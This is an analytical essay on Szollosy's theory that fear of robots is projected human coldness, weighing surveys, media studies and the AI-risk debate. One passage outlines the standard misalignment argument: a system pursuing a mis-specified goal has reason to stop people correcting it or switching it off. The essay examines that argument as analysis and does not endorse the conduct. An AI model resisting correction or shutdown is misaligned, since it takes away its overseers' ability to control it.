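Job fears look similar. In a representative sample of American workers, Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that people who thought a robot or AI might take their job were more likely to intend to retrain, change occupation or join a union. These are sensible responses to a practical problem. Worry about losing a job is enough to explain why someone would join a union, though a projected fear could perhaps lead to the same choice.

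### Meeting a robot

Szollosy has commented on a survey of attitudes to robots that the technology company Hexagon commissioned in October and November 2025. It covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries. In Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026), 52% of British adults said they felt worried that something might go wrong when they thought about interacting or working with robots, the highest figure of any country surveyed. The lowest was 29%, in South Korea. Only 30% of British adults had seen or used a robot in real life, compared with 73% in South Korea, according to Compare the Cloud's *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible*.

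The question about what "might go wrong" could cover anything from a massacre to a minor mishap. Asked about robots at work, 51% of adults worried about hacking or misuse, 41% about malfunction or physical harm, and 41% about job losses. In a second release, Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 40% said a robot colleague would be exciting and 38% said it would be frightening. This split is closer to the ambivalence Szollosy recommends than to the terror he sets out to explain. The survey also supports his loose use of the word "robot", since 56% of British adults said they considered AI chatbots robots.

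Szollosy told Hexagon that when people meet a robot, especially a small, friendly one, "the fear often disappears". In Compare the Cloud he calls familiarity "the antidote to fear". This fits oddly with his theory. If the monster is made of people's own hatred, it isn't obvious why briefly meeting a small robot should get rid of it, and in his 2015 chapter, meeting an unresponsive machine makes people recoil. He could reply that the encounter teaches people their fantasy is unreal, as a good mother's response teaches a baby. But a person who had only learned a mistaken idea from films would also calm down on meeting a harmless robot, and that explanation is simpler.

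Some direct evidence supports his observation. Bruckenberger and colleagues (2013), whose work Pintér summarises, interviewed people as they met a robot built for city streets. Science fiction had given them both high expectations and fears, which they adjusted to fit the real robot after meeting it.

The comparison between countries is much weaker evidence. Hexagon sells technology for industrial robotics, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that people will accept robots once they see more of them. Worry also doesn't consistently fall as exposure rises. Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else* reports that 44% of adults are worried in both China and Germany, although 75% of Chinese adults have seen or used a robot and only 38% of Germans have.

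Even a perfect match between the two sets of figures wouldn't show that contact reduces fear. Countries where people are relaxed about robots may buy more of them. South Korea and Britain also differ in their industries, their newspapers and perhaps in how readily people admit their worries to pollsters. And a pattern across nine countries may not hold for individuals, since the worried people in South Korea could be the ones who work with robots. Hexagon would need to compare people within each country or, better, follow them before and after they first use a robot.

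In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel (2019) analysed surveys of 80,396 people in 27 European countries between 2012 and 2017, when cleaning robots were reaching ordinary homes. Attitudes to robots got slightly worse, falling from 6.2 to 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 9. Comfort with a robot assistant at work fell further, from 5.1 to 4.2. Gnambs and Appel suggest that a technology with both benefits and dangers seems more attractive while it is still distant. More robots in a society don't guarantee less worry, though familiarity may still have helped the people who had it, since the study didn't measure how much contact each person had with robots.

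They also found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in general attitudes. This is relevant to the idea that Western culture especially dreads artificial beings. In 2013 Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn published a cross-cultural survey on that idea, using the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire. They proposed that Western cultures treat creation as taboo, whereas the Japanese may judge inventions on their merits. But the HRI Scale Database's *Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire (FSQ)* notes that their paper reported no test of whether the questionnaire measures what it is meant to, and that a 2015 study suggested a different set of underlying attitudes. It would therefore be unwise to rely much on the questionnaire's scores.

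China is a better test of whether stories cause the fear. Curran and colleagues (2020) found that Chinese newspapers treated AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, as less of a threat than American newspapers did. They attributed this partly to China's lack of a tradition of apocalyptic AI stories. Yet in Hexagon's survey, 44% of Chinese adults were worried about robots, compared with 45% of Americans. This isn't decisive, because Chinese audiences also watch Hollywood films, but a country's own fiction seems a poor guide to how many of its people are worried.

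### Telling the explanations apart

Projection, learning from media, unfamiliarity and realistic worry could all contribute to the same person's fear. They do make different predictions, however:

| Explanation | Who should be most afraid | What should reduce the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive projection | People with a coldness they can't admit to | Recognising the coldness as their own |
| Learning from media | People who have seen the most hostile robots in fiction | Seeing different stories |
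| Unfamiliarity | People who have never met a robot | Ordinary contact with one |
| Realistic worry | People with the most to lose, such as workers whom machines could replace | Better safeguards or job prospects |

Researchers would struggle to separate these with a survey alone, because a factory worker may watch a lot of films and also have good reason to worry. An experiment adapted from the method of Schimel and colleagues could separate them. Researchers would first record each person's viewing habits, contact with robots, job and general anxiety. A month later they would randomly assign people to groups. One group would get a false test result saying they were cold and calculating, and another would get one saying they were disorganised. A third would read that an acquaintance was cold, to check whether just thinking about coldness is enough. Other groups would watch a film about a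 ruthless robot, watch one about an equally ruthless human, spend half an hour with a real robot, or read an accurate account of how hackers could misuse it. A control group would do none of these.

Everyone would then watch the same video of an unfamiliar robot. Most would rate how cold, clumsy and dangerous it seemed and then rate their own coldness, but some in each group would rate only themselves. If Szollosy is right, people who had just learned that they were cold should find the robot colder and more dangerous, but no clumsier. After rating it, they should also describe themselves as warmer than those who rated only themselves. The bias alone would produce the first result but not the second. If films teach people to fear robots, the robot film should have more effect than the one about a human killer, and that effect should last at least a few weeks. Contact should help most among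 people who had never met a robot. The hacking account should raise fears of misuse more than fears of a robot's cruelty.

The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that their test results were false. A positive result would give Szollosy's theory the direct evidence about robots it currently lacks, but a negative one wouldn't refute it, because being called cold for a few minutes is much milder than the lifelong sense of unreality he describes.

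## What the article implies for the debate on AI risk, and how it has been used

Szollosy ends the 2016 article by advising robot designers to study the monsters in films and newspapers, because these suggest how the public will receive a new machine. He advises everyone else to become more ambivalent about robots and consider the good and the bad in them "in an informed and balanced way". This follows from his psychoanalytic argument, since the obvious cure for splitting the world into wholly good and wholly bad things is to see both qualities in the same thing. He doesn't ask anyone to stop building robots, and he rejects the stance of Alquist, who turns against technological progress in *R.U.R.* He borrows Asimov's point that Faust must face Mephistopheles but need not lose.

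The article's advice to designers is rather thin. They learn that people dread cold, unfeeling machines, but not whether to make robots look less human, make them more responsive, or do something else. A robot that people accept also isn't necessarily safe, since a friendly face would reassure them just as well if the machine had faulty brakes. Nor does ambivalence about a technology settle how dangerous it is or what to do about it, since people can appreciate that asbestos is an excellent insulator and still ban it.

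Szollosy finds some hope in recent fiction. In the second Terminator film, Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg protects the boy John Connor, and in *Pacific Rim* (2013) giant robots defend humanity. The Terminator is the better example of ambivalence, because audiences had already seen the same model as a murderer. The robots in *Pacific Rim* have human pilots, so they are weak evidence that people have come to trust machines that act on their own.

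### Does explaining the fear remove the danger?

Szollosy never assesses whether advanced AI is dangerous. A reader could still conclude from the article that fear of robots reveals something about the people who feel it, that the popular picture of the danger is distorted, or that there is no danger.

Szollosy's thesis is that our fear of robots reveals something about us. He also clearly thinks the popular picture of robots is distorted, since he says that imaginary monsters don't show what they are or will be like.

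Szollosy cites Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) only for the point that humanoid soldiers are inefficient. But in that book, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Armstrong argues that an AI more intelligent than humans could be extremely dangerous, largely because it is so hard to specify exactly what we want from it. On that view, the Terminator is misleading because it makes the threat look like something a hero could shoot. A reader who knew Armstrong only from Szollosy's citation might easily think Armstrong was dismissing the danger.

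Szollosy doesn't claim that there is no danger. He calls the public's fears "genuine or naïve" without deciding which, and he notes that predictions of mass job losses come from reputable sources as well as the popular press. Some of his wording does encourage the idea that there is none, such as his remark about paranoia that "the belief that we are being persecuted is our own fantasy". He also lists the headline about robots that decide whom to kill alongside the ones about a bionic ear and a prosthetic limb. The comparison with the Terminator may be silly in all three, but a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill people, unlike a bionic ear.

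Concluding that AI is harmless because fear of it comes from projection would commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false solely by how people came to hold it. Someone who got her fear of sharks from *Jaws* may still be swimming near one. If the film is her only reason for thinking there are sharks in the bay, realising this should make her less confident, but it doesn't give her evidence that the bay is safe. Similarly, if Szollosy is right, we can learn little about robots from the fact that many people dread them, but arguments for the danger that don't rely on that dread are unaffected.

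INSEAD Knowledge's *Will artificial intelligence kill us all* comes close to the fallacy by likening the fear that AI will overthrow humanity to a child's fear of the bogeyman. It also gives a better kind of reason, that people have used AI for a long time and this hasn't happened. That is limited reassurance, because the worry is mostly about systems more capable than the ones people have used so far. Korać (2024), in *Zašto strahujemo od robopokalipse?* ("Why do we fear the robopocalypse?"), examines films about an intelligence explosion, in which a machine rapidly makes itself more intelligent. He assumes from the start that such stories form part of an "irrational technophobic stance" in public opinion. An analysis of films might explain why people are irrational about AI, but it can't establish that they are.

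Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, first argue that a takeover is unlikely and only then ask why people worry about one. This order is better because it avoids the genetic fallacy. Their evidence is that superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. These figures aren't very comforting. Few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing, and humanity could lose control of AI without going extinct.

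Hilliard and Kazim are less careful when they blame films for "mass hysteria". Their example is an open letter, signed by almost 34,000 people, that asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A request for a temporary pause is not obviously hysterical, and answering it requires discussing the signatories' reasons. They also work for Holistic AI, an AI governance company with a commercial interest in the idea that the risks are manageable.

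### Does a dangerous machine have to want anything?

In a short blog post, *Lemoine Syndrome*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that people are projecting when they fear that AI will "want" to take over or to stop anyone unplugging it. He says evolution gave humans selfish motives and a habit of inferring what others think and feel, so they attribute those motives to a machine that feels and wants nothing. He thinks some of the Nobel-winning pioneers of AI are as prone to this as anyone else. In Jones's terms, this is closer to anthropomorphism than to Freud's defence mechanism, because Harnad doesn't describe anyone disowning a shameful wish.

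Harnad is probably right about people who imagine a computer resenting its captivity. But the usual argument for AI risk doesn't need a machine with feelings. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a system towards a goal that they can specify or measure, and this goal doesn't quite match what they want.
2. A capable system finds effective ways to reach the goal, including some that its developers would hate.
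3. If people correct the system or switch it off, it is less likely to reach the goal, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to stop them.

In this argument, saying that a system "wants" something means only that it picks actions that lead to that result. A chess program "wants" to win in this sense, and can beat people without any desire to humiliate them.

Hilliard and colleagues also describe the problem as one of misaligned goals, though they don't expect a takeover. One of their examples of harm from AI is Amazon's retired tool for screening job applications, which was biased against women without any hostility towards them. A machine that resists its makers is a much more extreme case. The argument that misaligned goals could produce one depends on future systems being good at long-term planning and on developers failing to notice and fix the mismatch in time. Either assumption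 could be wrong, but they are claims about engineering, and we can't settle them by studying human psychology. Harnad himself leaves room for the danger when he writes that AI just follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok". Such an algorithm might do as much damage as one with goals of its own.

Someone who agreed with Szollosy could object that people who worry about AI risk may also be projecting their own cold rationality, though they present it more carefully. The system they describe pursues a single goal with relentless logic and no feeling, which is almost exactly how he describes the robot monster. This resemblance doesn't refute their argument, because researchers can test whether real systems behave this way, whatever first made people worry about it.

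Projection could also make people too hopeful. In a footnote, Szollosy says that people sometimes project good qualities into robots, and that this might explain some of the enthusiasm of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. He adds that positive projection "isn't necessarily a good thing". So anyone who dismisses fears of AI because they are projections would have to dismiss many hopes for AI too. The overoptimistic predictions about the prisoner's dilemma in the experiment by He and colleagues are a small example of misplaced hope.

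### What Szollosy has written since

Szollosy develops the point about hope in *Living machines in our cultural imagination*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Living Machines*. He says public perceptions of robots and AI, positive or negative, are "hopelessly misinformed" because people rely on science fiction. He thinks the hopes also reveal anxieties about death and the future of the species. But he also insists that people's anxieties "cannot be dismissed merely as inaccuracies in need of correction".

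These claims are consistent if the anxieties are evidence about people and not about machines. But then the public has a strange role in the debate, because experts can study people's fears, much as an analyst studies a patient's dreams, without asking whether the fears are correct. Szollosy describes a more active role for the public in another of his handbook chapters, which introduces a group of contributions by different authors. He reports that these contributors want potential users to help decide how new technologies should work and what they should be for.

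Szollosy gives his fullest defence of the public in a Robohub essay, *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* (2016), published a month after Britain voted to leave the European Union. He builds on a talk by Hilary Sutcliffe, director of the organisation MATTER, who said that "protests are proxies for other issues". He argues that "the anxiety itself is real", whether or not it is valid. He thinks experts should still offer facts, but that if they dismiss people's fears and expect reasonable arguments to win easily, they patronise people with genuine worries and underestimate the power of stories.

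The essay also explains the fear differently from the article, which had come out only five months earlier. In the essay, Szollosy traces people's feeling that they have lost control of their lives to global capitalism. Because capitalism is complicated and faceless, people blame something with a face, such as an immigrant or a robot. Psychoanalysts would call this displacement, moving a feeling from its real cause to a more convenient target. It differs from projection because what people really fear is outside them. I doubt both can be the main explanation, and the political one is easier to check. If it is right, people who have lost secure work or whose towns have declined should be especially wary of robots, however warm or cold they believe themselves to be.

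Szollosy's practical advice is mostly about persuasion. He tells roboticists to find a good soundbite, tell a strong story, begin early and be careful what they promise. He warns that hype about dangers breeds distrust, as does hype about benefits, and jokes about how much money Sheffield could attract by opening a "Centre for Robots Will Kill Us All". He also wants researchers to include the public's concerns "at every level of decision-making". That is a much bigger commitment, because a roboticist could follow the advice about soundbites without letting anyone outside the laboratory change a decision.

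Jenny Kitzinger, who ran the British focus groups with Hughes, has criticised scientists for using what she calls the "sci-fi alibi", by which she means blaming science fiction for public concerns to avoid answering them. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) reports interviews in which experts named science fiction as the greatest influence on how the public sees AI, most often giving the Terminator as an example. This doesn't show that they were avoiding the public's concerns. One of them described the idea of robots taking over as "sci-fi-inspired fear" but allowed that it might be partly legitimate.

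Kitzinger's charge applies only partly to Szollosy. He takes the public's feelings seriously and tells his colleagues to do the same, but he began by asking why people are afraid, not whether their fear is justified. Interpreting a concern can also leave it unanswered. If a warehouse worker says that a robot will take her job and is told that she fears her own rationality, she still doesn't know whether she will have a job next year.

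Blaming films for people's fear of robots may also backfire. In his Independent article *Why haven't our fears of robots changed in a hundred years?*, Szollosy retells the standard robot story, in which a brilliant scientist backed by a greedy corporation builds a sentient machine. Some people warn of the danger, and others dismiss them as Luddites or hopeless romantics, but the warnings turn out to be right. An expert who tells a worried audience that it has watched too many films is therefore behaving like the characters who wrongly dismiss the warnings. The headline's claim that fears haven't changed is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 article, where Szollosy thought popular images of robots were becoming more positive.

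### Who has used the argument

Researchers who cite the 2016 article work on many subjects, few of them close to AI risk. Ma, Tojib and Tsarenko studied whether people would accept sex robots, and Enrico Beltramini wrote a theological essay on whether ethical rules could govern machines capable of extreme wrongdoing. Irene Cambra-Badii and two colleagues reviewed how academics use *Frankenstein* to discuss ethics. Mikael Wahlström used media coverage and questionnaires to examine how people imagined a driverless metro in Helsinki. Wahlström's approach would suit Szollosy's question well because it compares media coverage with what the public says.

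A master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Artificial Intelligence Through the (Red) Looking Glass* (2020), makes more direct use of Szollosy. It combines his idea of projection with a theory of how films steer an audience's sympathy, and applies both to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Ex Machina* and *Bicentennial Man*. It argues that people fear robots partly because they project their own violent tendencies onto them. This keeps Szollosy's general claim about violence but drops his emphasis on cold reason, which is the more distinctive part of his argument. The thesis also concludes that robots unsettle people by reminding them that they will die, an explanation Szollosy accepts but sets aside. It finds, too, that a film can make viewers sympathise with an artificial being and then leave them feeling betrayed. That is a fair description of *Ex Machina*, but projection isn't needed to explain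 the feeling, because the filmmakers deliberately mislead the audience.

A 2023 computational study also lists Szollosy's article among its references. It uses machine learning to compare the text of *Frankenstein* with nine films about AI made between 1979 and 2018. This kind of method could support his claim that film robots descend from Shelley's creature, but it couldn't show why the resemblance frightens people.

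Other writers, including Jones and Tlili, make similar arguments without citing Szollosy, so their work isn't evidence of his influence. Tlili suggests that fear of a rogue AI often reflects fear of humanity's own destructive capabilities, which is very close to Szollosy's view. But Tlili also warns that AI might overtake humans if people keep improving it and neglect their own development, and he calls for regulation. He evidently sees no conflict between explaining the fear this way and thinking AI could be dangerous.

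Lukacs (2026), in *Psychosociotechnical Imaginaries*, takes a Jungian approach to the subject. She describes a process of "synthetic Othering", which begins inside the mind and ends with people meeting part of themselves in a machine that seems alien. She thinks people should recognise AI as "both an extension and a mirror of the human psyche". The word "extension" adds to the comparison because a tool that extends human abilities, unlike a mirror, can cause real harm.

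Elżbieta Sala-Hołubowicz, a Polish philosopher and psychoanalytic therapist, draws the clearest practical conclusion. In *Sztuczna czy wyprojektowana?* ("Artificial or projected?", 2025), which relies on several of the same analysts as Szollosy but doesn't cite him, she proposes calling AI "projected" intelligence because the word "artificial" makes it sound like an alien with a will of its own. She argues that people project their creativity into it as well as their cruelty. She compares people who post AI-generated work with the comment "it's not me, it's AI" to a photographer who credits the camera. She also thinks people swing between feeling almost godlike for having created AI and feeling useless beside it, and takes these extremes as a sign that they are defending themselves against reality.

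She still takes the public's worries seriously. She says that fears of losing work are not unfounded, citing an estimate that 14% of jobs in OECD countries are highly automatable and another 32% could change substantially. Her main concern is that people will use AI to get rid of guilt. She argues that humans can act without empathy on their own, but need something outside themselves to blame. She therefore holds people fully responsible for what AI does. That is a useful warning to a company that might blame its software for a bad decision, but it doesn't settle which people are responsible when a system does something that neither its developers nor its users intended.
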